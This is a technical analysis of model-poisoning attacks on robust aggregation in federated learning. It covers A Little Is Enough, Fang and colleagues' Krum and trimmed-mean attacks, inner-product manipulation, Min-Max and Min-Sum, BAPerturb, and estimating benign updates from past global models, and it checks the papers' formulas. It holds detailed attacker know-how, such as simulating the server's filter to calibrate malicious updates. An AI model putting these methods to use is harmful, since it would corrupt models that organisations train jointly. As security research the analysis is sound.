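This formula divides by the wrong number. Only the *n* − *m* benign clients can lie beyond the malicious value, and 4% of 26 clients is about one client, not two. The preprint says there will be enough of them "with high probability", but the chance of at least two is only about 28%. The version submitted to NeurIPS seems to have corrected this. In the conference's published reviews of *A Little Is Enough*, a referee writes the condition as

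$$\Phi(z) \le \frac{n-m-s}{n-m}$$

which gives *z* = 1.43 for the same example. Two benign clients then lie beyond the malicious value on average, and the chance of at least two is about 60%. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) puts the limit for this setting at about 1.5, which is closer to the corrected formula.

The preprint's experiments use 51 clients, and far fewer of them are compromised than in the example. The table compares the *z* in these experiments with the *z* each formula allows.

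| Clients | Compromised | *s* | *z*, preprint formula | *z*, corrected formula | *z* used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | example only |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 (MNIST) |
| 51 | 10 (about 20%) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.0 (CIFAR-10) |

The preprint's safety margin, the gap between 1.5 and 1.75, doesn't apply to these experiments, because 1.75 is the limit for an attacker with nearly half the clients. The attacker here has 12 of 51 clients, so a *z* of 1.5 is two and a half times the limit given by the preprint's formula.

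### Why the attack works beyond its own limit

The attack still did a lot of damage, so it evidently doesn't need to control the median. In the preprint's CIFAR-10 experiments, with 20% of clients compromised and *z* = 1, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, because accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%.

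In a rough calculation with Gaussian values, ten malicious values at 1σ among 41 benign ones shift the mean by 0.2σ and the median by about 0.3σ. The trimmed mean in these experiments averages the *n* − 2*m* values nearest the median. Since the median has moved towards the malicious values, the rule keeps most of them and discards more low benign values than high ones, which shifts its result by about 0.5σ. Bulyan first reduces the pool to 31 updates. If all ten malicious ones get through, they make up about a third of the pool instead of a fifth, and the result shifts by 0.7σ to 0.8σ. When Krum selects a malicious update, the model shifts by the full 1σ.

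| Aggregation rule | Calculated shift | Reported relative drop | Accuracy under attack | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% | 17 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% | 27 points |
| Bulyan | 0.7–0.8σ | 52% | 29% | 31 points |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% | 39 points |

The damage rises with the calculated shift. Its size is also about right, judging by a separate test in the preprint that shifted all clients' parameters and used no defence. A shift of 0.5σ reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 28.4%, and 1σ reduced it to 20.9%. Accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits was much less sensitive, falling from 96.1% to 77.8% even at 1.5σ. The preprint attributes this to clients agreeing sooner on an easy task, which leaves less spread to exploit.

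Averaging therefore resists this attack best, although a single client can defeat averaging in other ways. The preprint suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule could use one client to attack averaging and the rest to apply the small shift.

Krum fails for a different reason than the trimmed mean. In a model with many parameters, the squared distance between two independent benign gradients is about 2*V*. The squared distance between a malicious update and a benign one is (1 + *z*²)*V*, and a malicious update's distance from its own copies is zero. With 12 of 51 clients compromised, Krum scores each update by adding up its 37 smallest squared distances to other updates, then selects the update with the lowest score. For *z* = 1, a malicious update has 11 distances of zero and 26 of 2*V*, for a score of 52*V*. A benign update scores 74*V*, so Krum selects a malicious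 one.

For *z* = 1.5 the malicious score rises to 84.5*V*, so Krum should reject the update, but the preprint reports that Krum selected it on MNIST. This is probably because some benign clients are noisier than others. A malicious update needs only 26 benign neighbours and can leave out the 13 noisiest clients, whereas a benign update has fewer close neighbours to choose from. When Krum was used on CIFAR-10 with *z* = 1, compromising only 5% of clients (two or three) cut accuracy by a third.

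Later papers often choose *z* by experiment. *FedSECA* (2024) found the formula ineffective in a cross-silo setting and set *z* slightly above 1. With few clients, the formula can give a *z* close to zero. If two of ten clients are compromised, the corrected version gives *z* = 0, so the attacker sends the estimated mean unchanged. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) instead picks the scale that moves the result furthest from the average of the honest inputs. Two papers that test "A Little Is Enough" may therefore use attacks of quite different strength.

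### Whose mean and standard deviation?

Researchers also disagree about what this attacker has to know. Baruch and colleagues call the attack non-omniscient. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of the benign gradients, yet they test it both with and without that knowledge.

The algorithm needs only the compromised clients' parameters, but the preprint has no experiment comparing an attacker who sees the benign updates with one who estimates them. One NeurIPS referee complained that the evaluation did not specify whether the 12 malicious clients were omniscient. If they were, the referee wrote, nothing in the paper would support its claim of a non-omniscient attack. The same referee asked what counts as a "representative portion" of the clients, which the paper says the attacker needs.

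Later papers describe the attack both with estimated statistics and with the honest clients' actual statistics. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), malicious clients jointly estimate the mean and standard deviation. *FedSECA* repeats the claim that malicious clients' own data suffice, but then defines both quantities over the honest clients. *Fixing by Mixing* and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* also use honest clients' statistics. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the attacker observes all messages between the server and the honest clients. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) even cites Baruch and colleagues as the source for an omniscient attacker. A result reported for "A Little Is Enough" may therefore not show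 how well the attack works from estimates.

### Placing values at the edge of the benign range

The attack by Fang and colleagues aims for the edge of the benign range, which an attacker with partial knowledge has to estimate. The attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter *j* from its own clients' honest local models, and estimates whether the parameter would rise or fall without an attack. If it expects a rise, it draws *m* values between $\mu_j - 4\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j - 3\sigma_j$, one for each compromised client. If it expects a fall, it draws them between $\mu_j + 3\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + 4\sigma_j$. Fang and colleagues use the same attack against the median.

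With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, Fang and colleagues put the probability that a malicious value lies beyond all 80 benign ones at 0.898 to 0.998. The lower figure is for a value exactly 3σ from the mean:

$$\Phi(3)^{80} \approx 0.898$$

This calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known. The attacker estimates both from 20 clients, so Student's *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom applies, and the chance that a given benign value exceeds the estimated 3σ point rises from 0.13% to about 0.43%. The probability that none of the 80 benign values exceeds that point is at least 0.71, and closer to 0.8 by numerical integration. At 4σ, the probability is at least 0.96.

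However, the attack weakens very little if the malicious values fall short of the most extreme benign value. With β = 20, the trimmed mean averages 60 values. When all the malicious values lie beyond the benign ones, the server discards them along with the 20 benign values at the other end, which shifts the average of the rest by 0.42σ. The median moves by 0.32σ. If one benign value instead lies at 3.5σ and the malicious ones are at 3σ, the server discards that benign value and keeps a malicious one in its place. This lowers the trimmed mean by 0.5σ/60, or less than 0.01σ.

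Malicious values closer to the centre would do nearly as well. In the same setting, values at 1.5σ would shift the trimmed mean by about 0.39σ, and values at 1σ would shift it by 0.31σ. Doubling the distance from 1.5σ to 3σ increases the shift by less than a tenth but makes the update much easier to distinguish. An update with every parameter 3σ to 4σ out lies about 3.5√*V* from the benign mean, whereas a benign update lies about √*V* away. This difference does not matter to a rule that handles each parameter separately, but a filter on whole-vector distances would reject the malicious update. Fang and colleagues use a different attack for Krum.

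An error in the estimated direction matters much more than an error in the spread, because the attack then moves the parameter by the same 0.42σ in the direction that helps training. If ρ, the squared length of the true gradient divided by *V*, is 0.1 and all parameters are alike, an attacker with 20 clients gets about 92% of the directions right. The changes to the other 8% of parameters partly offset the damage.

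Fang and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the spread but doesn't push values in a chosen direction. Each compromised client draws random values from a Gaussian fitted to all clients' local models, so some values are too high and others too low. In most of their tests, the attack barely changed the error rate.

### Reversing the mean

Inner-product manipulation needs only an estimate of the mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, start from the condition for training to make progress. For a small learning rate, the loss changes in one round by approximately

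$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla F(w_t),\, A \rangle$$

where *A* is the aggregate. If its inner product with the true gradient is negative, the loss goes up. A guarantee that *A* stays within some distance of the true gradient doesn't prevent this once the gradient is shorter than that distance, as it eventually will be when training approaches a minimum.

In one attack, every compromised client sends −ε times the mean of the benign gradients, and the best ε depends on the aggregation rule. If the server uses plain averaging and *m* of the *n* clients are compromised, the attack reverses the aggregate when ε exceeds (*n* − *m*)/*m*, which is 4 for 10 compromised clients out of 50.

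Against the median, a large ε works because it puts all the malicious values on one side. In Xie and colleagues' example, three benign clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. They prove that such a reversal is possible when malicious clients are one short of half and every entry of the true gradient is smaller than

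$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-m-1}}$$

where σ is a lower bound on the standard deviation of each entry. For 25 clients with 12 compromised, this is 0.29σ. The proof covers any distribution, so the condition is stricter than it usually needs to be. The median in this case is the smallest of 13 benign values, which for a Gaussian lies 1.67σ below the mean on average.

An attack on Krum needs a small ε, so that the malicious updates stay close enough to the benign ones to be selected. Suppose six benign clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each malicious value has a Krum score of 0.0244, while the lowest benign score is 0.0304, so the server adopts −0.1. Xie and colleagues' theorem for Krum, however, requires more than 52 benign clients for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1, along with limits on how the benign gradients are spread.

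In practice the attack worked with far fewer clients. Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and began the attack after training had made some progress. With 11 clients compromised, Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but it withstood ε = 10. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, and Xie and colleagues say this is why Krum had appeared safe. With 12 clients compromised, the median failed at positive ε. Training with the median made no progress even at ε = 0, when the malicious clients sent only zeros.

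Xie and colleagues assume an attacker that can spy on the server and on every benign client. But if the compromised clients are a random sample of all clients, the average of their honest gradients, $\bar g_m$, can replace the benign mean. Its expected value is the true gradient μ, so

$$E\langle \mu,\, -\varepsilon \bar g_m \rangle = -\varepsilon\|\mu\|^2$$

On average, the malicious update points against the true gradient as strongly as it would if the attacker knew the gradient exactly. Sampling error adds noise in other directions.

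Sampling error has almost no effect on whether Krum accepts the update, because a small ε shrinks the error along with the rest of the update. With ten compromised clients, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the squared distance between the malicious update and a benign gradient is about 1.12*V*, compared with 2*V* between two benign gradients. Sampling error accounts for only 0.001*V* of the 1.12*V*. Krum would select this update even if only one client sent it. The model then moves backwards, but its expected step is only a tenth as long as a benign one, so training mostly stalls rather than reversing.

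Sampling error matters more against the median. A large ε gives each malicious value the opposite sign from the attacker's estimate. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the attack pushes the parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

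## How does an attacker rehearse the server's filter on its own gradients?

An attacker who has estimated the benign mean still needs to know how far it can move from that mean before the server rejects its update. *A Little Is Enough* sets the distance with a formula, and Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean always uses three to four standard deviations. The attacker can also find the limit by experiment. It uses its own honest gradients in place of the benign clients' updates, adds a malicious update, runs the server's aggregation rule on the mixture, and adjusts the malicious update until it is as far from the mean as the rule allows.

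### Getting Krum to pick a crafted model

Krum is easy to rehearse because it outputs one client's update, so the attacker only has to check whether Krum picks the malicious one. Fang and colleagues want that update to push every parameter against the direction it would have taken without the attack. They limit the search to models of the form

$$w' = w_t - \lambda s$$

where *s* is +1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. The crafted model starts from the global model the server has just broadcast and moves every parameter the same distance λ the wrong way. They also tried starting from the model that Krum would have selected without the attack, but this worked less well.

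The other compromised clients send near-copies of the crafted model. These copies fill *m* − 1 of the *n* − *m* − 2 neighbour places in the crafted model's Krum score and add almost nothing to it. With 100 clients and 20 compromised, the crafted model then needs to be close to only 59 of the 80 benign models. Exact copies would score even better, but the server could easily spot them, so the attacker varies each one by a distance of up to 0.01.

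With full knowledge, the attacker uses the distances between benign models to calculate a value that λ cannot exceed. It starts there and halves λ until Krum selects the crafted model. With partial knowledge, it replaces everything it can't see with its own honest models:

1. It estimates *s* from the average of its *m* honest local models.
2. It treats the same *m* models as if they were the benign clients, adds one crafted model and runs Krum on the set.
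3. It halves λ until Krum selects the crafted model.
4. If λ falls below 0.00001 first, it adds another copy of the crafted model and searches again, repeating this until Krum selects one.

If the attacker keeps adding copies, Krum will eventually select one. For example, if the attacker has 20 honest models and counts every copy as a compromised client, Krum compares each model with its 18 nearest neighbours. With 19 copies, each has 18 others at distance zero, so Krum selects one of them whatever the value of λ.

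The estimate of *s* is often wrong. Fang and colleagues measured its accuracy in their trimmed-mean attack, which estimates directions in the same way. For a neural network trained on the MNIST digits, with a fifth of the clients compromised, the attacker got 72% of the directions right with 50 clients and 76% with 100. Even for parameters whose true gradient is zero, such an attacker would match the sign about 65% of the time.

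The search for λ is also coarse. If the true limit is 1 and the search starts at 1.9, it stops at 0.95. If it starts at 2.1, it tries 1.05, fails, and stops at 0.525. The attack can therefore lose up to half of the available shift through the search alone, even when the attacker sees every benign model.

### A reference plus a scaled perturbation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr extend the rehearsal to other aggregation rules. Their malicious update is the benign reference $\hat\mu$ plus a perturbation *p*, scaled by γ:

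$$g_{mal} = \hat\mu + \gamma p$$

Ideally the attacker would choose *p* and γ together to move the server's output as far as possible from the reference. That is hard to optimise because most robust rules are not differentiable, so the attacker fixes *p* and searches only for γ. They try three perturbations:

| Perturbation | Formula | Effect of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | $-\hat\mu / \lVert\hat\mu\rVert$ | moves the update a distance γ against the mean |
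| Inverse standard deviation | $-\hat\sigma$ | moves each parameter by γ of its standard deviations |
| Inverse sign | $-\mathrm{sign}(\hat\mu)$ | moves every parameter by γ, against its mean |

The second perturbation is the one from *A Little Is Enough* with the sign reversed, but γ comes from a test instead of a formula.

The search starts by testing a large γ. It lowers γ after a failure and, unlike Fang and colleagues' search, raises it after a success. It halves the step each time and stops when γ is within a small tolerance of the last value that passed.

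The criterion for passing the filter depends on the aggregation rule. Krum must select a malicious update. Multi-Krum and Bulyan average several updates, so the attacker requires all *m* malicious updates to be selected, which leaves the fewest places for benign ones. The trimmed mean and the median never reject a whole update, so the attacker instead looks for the γ that moves the simulated output furthest from the reference.

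Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write out these tests for an attacker who sees all the benign updates. They say an attacker who doesn't see them needs only one change, which is to compute the reference from the *m* compromised clients' honest gradients. But the simulated rule also takes benign updates as inputs, so this attacker has to use its honest gradients there too.

Without access to benign updates, this attack reduces the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, by 43.1 points on CIFAR-10 when the server uses Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a reduction of 19.8 points for Fang and colleagues' attack in the same setting, and they attribute the difference to this attack's finer search and better choice of perturbation. The comparison may be unfair to the older attack, because they describe it as starting from the mean of the benign gradients, while the original starts from the broadcast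 global model. The version they tested is closer to an alternative that Fang and colleagues found less effective.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can't simulate it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead assume that a robust server removes updates that lie outside the cluster of benign ones. *XFED* calls such attacks aggregation-agnostic, as opposed to aggregation-targeted.

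Their Min-Max attack uses the largest γ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

With full knowledge, *i* and *j* run over the honest gradients of all *n* clients, including those the compromised clients would have sent. With partial knowledge, the indices, the mean and the perturbation use only the honest gradients of the *m* compromised clients. All compromised clients then upload the same vector. Both attacks are still used as standard tests. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes them as limits on the distance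 to benign updates, which is strictly accurate only with full knowledge.

Take three honest gradients with two parameters each, (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Their mean is (1, 1). The distances between them are 3.16, 3.61 and 1, so the limit is 3.61, or √13. With the inverse unit vector, the malicious update is (1 − *t*, 1 − *t*), where *t* = γ/√2. The honest gradient furthest from it is (3, 0), at a squared distance of

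$$(2+t)^2 + (1-t)^2 = 5 + 2t + 2t^2$$

Setting this equal to 13 gives *t* = 1.56 and γ = 2.21. The attacker uploads (−0.56, −0.56), which reverses both parameters.

The search starts at γ = 8 with a first step of 4, then tries 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 as it approaches 2.21. The pseudocode in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr starts with a step half as large. As printed, the search would try 6, 5 and 4.5 and never get below 4, so the attacker must either start at no more than twice the limit or use the larger step.

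The result changes a great deal if the attacker controls only two of the three clients and can't see the other gradient:

| Honest gradients the attacker has | Reference | Largest distance | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | (1, 1) | 3.61 | (−0.56, −0.56) |
| (3, 0) and (0, 2) | (1.5, 1) | 3.61 | (−0.58, −0.39) |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.16 | (−0.16, −0.05) |
| (0, 1) and (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) | 1 | (0, 1) |

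In the last row, the attacker happens to control the two clients whose gradients agree. It concludes that the server tolerates very little deviation, so it uploads exactly what an honest client would have sent.

Min-Sum doesn't need a search. Because $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the same gradients that enter the sums, both sides of the condition contain the total squared distance of the honest gradients from $\hat\mu$. Subtracting that total and dividing by the number of gradients leaves

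$$\gamma \lVert p \rVert \le \max_i \lVert g_i - \hat\mu \rVert$$

The malicious update can therefore be as far from the mean, in any direction, as the furthest honest gradient is. In the example, (3, 0) is √5 ≈ 2.24 from the mean, so γ is 2.24 and the attacker uploads (−0.58, −0.58).

That is slightly further than Min-Max allows, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter of the two. They say this is why Min-Sum works better against Krum, which rejects updates that are too far out, and Min-Max works better against rules that average many updates. Their results do show this pattern. When the attacker sees no benign updates, Min-Sum reduces accuracy by 25.3 points against Krum on MNIST and Min-Max by only 0.7, while against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, Min-Max reduces it by 38.7 points and Min-Sum by 27.9.

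The printed formula does not guarantee the difference in radius that is supposed to cause this. In a large model where all clients' gradients are equally noisy and nearly independent, both constraints put the malicious update about √*V* from the reference. The explanation would fit better if Min-Sum used the smallest of the honest gradients' sums instead of the largest. That is one way to read the paper's wording ("the sum of distances of any benign gradient"). The example would then give γ = 1 and an upload of (0.29, 0.29), well inside the Min-Max limit. When comparing Min-Sum results, it helps to check which version the code uses.

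### Choosing the perturbation in a small simulation

Whether the attack works at all can depend on the choice of perturbation. Against Krum on MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the inverse sign reduced accuracy by 24.1 points, but the inverse unit vector raised it by 4.7. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the inverse standard deviation reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 16.3 for the inverse sign and 14.2 for the inverse unit vector. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the inverse unit vector reduced accuracy the most against every rule in their comparison.

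The increase on MNIST may occur because the attack reverses the mean only if γ exceeds the mean's length. If the filter keeps γ below that, the malicious update is a shortened version of the attacker's average gradient and still points in a helpful direction. The attack can then improve training, because Krum would otherwise have adopted a single client's noisier gradient.

The attacker can't observe in advance which perturbation will do the most damage, so it tests them on a smaller system of its own. For MNIST, where 20 of 100 clients are compromised, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the attacker use the compromised clients' clean data to simulate 20 benign clients, and add 4 malicious ones. The attacker trains this small system once under each perturbation and uses the most damaging one in the real system. If it doesn't know the aggregation rule, it simulates several and picks the perturbation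 that is the most damaging for the largest number of rules.

Across the aggregation rules, datasets and models tested, the best perturbation in the small system was also the best in the full one. This held for FEMNIST too, a handwriting dataset in which each client has one person's writing, so the result doesn't seem to depend on clients having interchangeable data. The differences between perturbations are often large, which makes their ranking easier to reproduce than an exact limit on γ.

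The method needs a fair amount of clean data. Twenty MNIST clients together hold 12,000 images, enough to train a reasonable digit classifier. An attacker with a few phones and a large model would have a much less realistic simulation.

### Why the rehearsal can mislead

Krum uses fewer neighbours in the rehearsal than in the real round, and the crafted update usually has a different share of supporters. For a large model whose clients have independent, equally noisy gradients, the size of the effect of these differences follows from the same squared distances as in the Krum calculation for *A Little Is Enough*. The squared distance is about 2*V* between two honest gradients, and about *V* + *D*² between an honest gradient and a malicious update at distance *D* from the true gradient.

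With 100 clients and 20 compromised, the server adds up 78 distances for each update. A malicious update has 19 copies at distance zero and needs 59 benign neighbours, while a benign update scores about 156*V*. Krum selects the malicious one if

$$59\,(V + D^2) < 156\,V$$

which means that *D* can be up to 1.28√*V*. In a rehearsal with 20 honest gradients and one crafted one, Krum adds up 18 distances, and the crafted update has no copies to help it. The limit is then √*V*, so the rehearsal makes the attacker too cautious by about a fifth. With five crafted copies, roughly the same proportion as in the real round, the rehearsal gives 1.25√*V*.

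Adding more copies than that makes the rehearsal easier to pass than the real round. When λ is nearly zero, Fang and colleagues' crafted model amounts to a zero update. If the true gradient is long compared with the noise, say with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 2V$, the honest gradients are closer to each other than to that update, and the rehearsal finds a solution only with eight copies. In the real round, 20 crafted models among 100 are too few, and Krum rejects them even at the smallest λ.

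Unequal noise causes a different error. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, and the 80 benign clients are likely to include some whose updates are closer to their neighbours than any of the attacker's 20. The malicious update then needs a lower score to be selected than it did in the rehearsal, so it can overshoot the real limit.

Min-Max depends on the largest distance between any two updates, and an attacker with 20 of 100 clients sees only 190 of the 4,950 pairs. If the compromised clients are a random sample, they include the most distant pair 3.8% of the time. This hardly matters if all pairs are about √(2*V*) apart, as in a large model with equally noisy clients, but it matters more when a few clients have unusual data. The attacker's maximum can't exceed the true one, so missing the most distant pair can only make the limit stricter. The update can still land outside the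 true limit, though, because the attacker's reference is also inaccurate.

If the fake clients all compute the full gradient on the same data, the largest distance between their gradients is zero, so Min-Max permits no shift. A single compromised client with one gradient has the same problem.

Some rules also depend on a record that the attacker can't see. Adaptive federated averaging gives each client a weight that falls when the server discards its update. The server uses these weights to average the updates, then discards any whose direction differs too much from the average. To simulate this rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that all clients have equal weights. Their attack still reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 46.8 points without access to benign updates, so a rehearsal can work without matching the server's filter in every detail.

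A wrong guess about the rule itself can cost much more. Fang and colleagues prepared partial-knowledge attacks for one rule and used them against others, with a logistic regression model on MNIST. The attack impacts, in percentage points, were:

| Attack prepared for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 13 | 7 |

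An attack prepared for Krum stays close enough to the benign updates for Krum to select it, so it moves an average only a little. An attack prepared for the trimmed mean lies too far from the benign updates for Krum to select.

### Newer attacks

Some newer optimisation attacks are designed separately for each robust rule, which assumes the attacker knows which rule the server runs. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Its attacker knows the aggregation rule and any added defences and can simulate them, but has no access to benign clients' data or updates. A coordinator collects the colluding clients' updates before they go to the server and keeps a history of them so it can change the manipulation from round to round. The colluding clients don't communicate with each other directly.

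*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced BAPerturb, which models the server's filter as a general boundary around acceptable updates instead of simulating a particular rule. A hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum's, excludes every update outside it. Semi-soft and soft boundaries reduce the influence of suspicious updates without excluding them. The attacker looks for an update near the boundary that the server will still accept, then perturbs it.

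For a hard boundary, the attacker first needs a centre *c*. It uses the gradient information that the server sent in the previous round. It compares the controlled clients' gradients with this centre and treats those with a high enough cosine similarity as inside the boundary. To find a starting point for the malicious update, it then minimises

$$1 - \cos(g, c) + \gamma \lVert g - c \rVert$$

while keeping the cosine above one threshold and the distance from the centre above another. Here γ weighs distance against direction. If *g* can be any vector, the solution is a lengthened or shortened copy of the centre, which does little harm in itself. The damage has to come mainly from the next step, which flips the signs of some entries.

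Zhao and colleagues do not make clear which clients' gradients the attacker can see. The cosine test uses only the controlled clients' gradients, but they say the optimisation chooses from a set of gradients "consisting of local clients in each round", which could mean every client. An attacker without access to benign updates could run the method on its own gradients, but the published results may not apply to that attacker.

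Those results come from a cross-device setting in which the server samples 10% of clients each round, out of 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, BAPerturb raised the error rate of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 90%, the level of random guessing, under 7 of 13 aggregation rules and defences. Under Multi-Krum, BAPerturb raised the error to only 46%, while the Min-Max attack raised it to 90%. With BAPerturb, the error was 18% under FLAME and 20% under RoseAgg. A general test of direction can therefore miss what a specific filter checks, and BAPerturb's test also depends on whether the previous round's broadcast predicts the current round well.

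## What can past global models add to the estimate?

Past global models add information about every client's updates through the previous round, whereas the attacker's own gradients come from only a few clients in the current round. If the server takes a plain average, a compromised client can subtract its own contribution from the last change in the global model and recover the other clients' combined contribution exactly.

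### Recovering the last round

Let $u_i$ be client *i*'s update, written as a change in weights. The server adds the weighted average $\sum \alpha_i u_i$ to the global model, with weights that sum to 1. For a compromised client *a*,

$$\sum_{i \neq a} \alpha_i u_i = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \alpha_a u_a$$

The client knows every term on the right-hand side. Suppose there are ten clients with equal weights, and a parameter rose by 0.030 in the last round when client *a* uploaded −0.10. That upload contributed −0.010, so the other nine clients together contributed 0.040, and their average update was 0.040/0.9 = 0.044. An attacker who controls several clients subtracts all their uploads in the same way.

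Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the calculation uses only the broadcasts and the client's own upload. If only one other client takes part, the result is that client's update. In a federation of two hospitals, each can therefore work out the other's update after every round.

The subtraction gives a wrong estimate if the attacker doesn't know how the server combined the updates. Servers often weight clients by their number of training examples, and a client knows its own number but may not know the total. If client *a*'s weight were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the others' average would be 0.037. If the weights were equal but the server halved the average before applying it, the others' average would be 0.078.

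Robust rules cause different errors. A trimmed mean might discard the attacker's upload of −0.10 as an extreme value. The change of 0.030 would then already be an average of benign values, and correcting it for the upload would make it less accurate. Krum copies one client's update, so the attacker learns that update in full if the client is benign, but learns nothing new about the benign updates if the client is malicious. An attacker who misses rounds sees only the total change over that period.

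### Allowing for the others in a targeted attack

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who controls only one client and wants the model to misclassify chosen inputs. In their main experiment, ten clients train a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and the attacker wants it to classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker. The attacker's client trains on that image labeled as a sneaker and multiplies the resulting update by ten to offset the averaging with nine other updates.

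This basic attack ignores what the other nine do in the same round. To allow for them, the attacker assumes that they will contribute what they contributed per round, on average, since round $t'$, when the server last selected its client:

$$\hat u_{others} = \frac{w_t - w_{t'} - \alpha_a u_a}{t - t'}$$

As printed in the paper, the formula subtracts the whole upload instead of its weighted share. In the ten-client example, this gives 0.130 instead of 0.040. The paper's averaging rule requires the weight, so the omission may only be a misprint.

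The attacker can correct for the other clients' updates after optimisation by computing the malicious update as before, then subtracting ten times the estimate from it. If the estimate is right, the others' contributions cancel and the global model ends up where the attacker's training ended. The attacker can also correct before optimisation by starting the malicious training from the point the others are likely to move the model to, and so look for a change that works in combination with theirs.

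Only the correction before optimisation helped. The table shows the global model's confidence in the wrong label under the basic attack and a stealthier one that alternates between training on the target image and training to look benign.

| Round | Basic | Basic with estimate | Stealthier | Stealthier with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
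| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The estimate gains the attacker about one round. Applying the correction after optimisation made the attack less successful and disturbed the training of the global model. This is unsurprising, because correcting with even a perfect estimate would cancel everything the benign clients had learned in that round, and this attacker wants the model to stay accurate on other images.

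Bhagoji and colleagues also ran their attacks with 100 clients, of which the server selected ten at random per round. They report no results for the estimate in that setting, although the attacker needs to divide by $t - t'$ only when it misses rounds, as can happen with random selection. They use past global models to hide the attack, by penalising a malicious update for its distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round.

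### History against a fresh sample

An attacker who wants a benign reference can use last round's benign average or the current average of its own honest gradients. The latter has an expected squared error of *V*/*m* against the true gradient. Last round's average covers more clients but is out of date. If the true gradient has moved a distance *D* since then, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{V}{n-m} + D^2$$

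History is therefore the better guide as long as

$$D^2 < V\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n-m}\right)$$

With 10 of 50 clients compromised, the sampling error is 0.1*V* for the fresh sample and 0.025*V* for history, so history gives the better estimate if *D*² is below 0.075*V*. For ρ = 0.1 and a gradient that keeps its length, the gradient can turn by 51° between rounds before the fresh sample becomes the better choice. The table gives the corresponding figures for other numbers of compromised clients out of 50.

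| Compromised clients | Error of own average, in √*V* | Error of last round's average without drift, in √*V* | History wins if *D*² is below | Turn this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.98*V* | any |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.18*V* | 84° |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.075*V* | 51° |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.017*V* | 24° |

The attacker can also combine the two estimates. Their sampling errors are independent, so the best combination gives each a weight inversely proportional to its expected squared error. With ten compromised clients and *D*² = 0.075*V*, the two estimates are equally accurate, and averaging them cuts the error from 0.32√*V* to 0.22√*V*.

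When clients hold different kinds of data, past global models are more useful than the attacker's own sample if the same clients take part in every round. The previous round's average update already reflects whatever is unusual about the benign clients' data, so this causes little error when the attacker uses that average to predict the next one. An estimate from the compromised clients' data stays biased if those clients are not typical. In cross-device training, the server selects different clients each round, which removes much of the benefit of using past models.

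These calculations do not show how large *D* is in practice. It should be small when the learning rate is small, because the model and its gradient then change little from round to round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) also provides indirect evidence. In an experiment on MNIST, they ran Fang and colleagues' attack against the trimmed mean, with an attacker who saw all participating benign clients' models, and counted how many entries of the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. This attack normally pushes each parameter against the benign direction, so a change of sign means that the benign direction has probably reversed.

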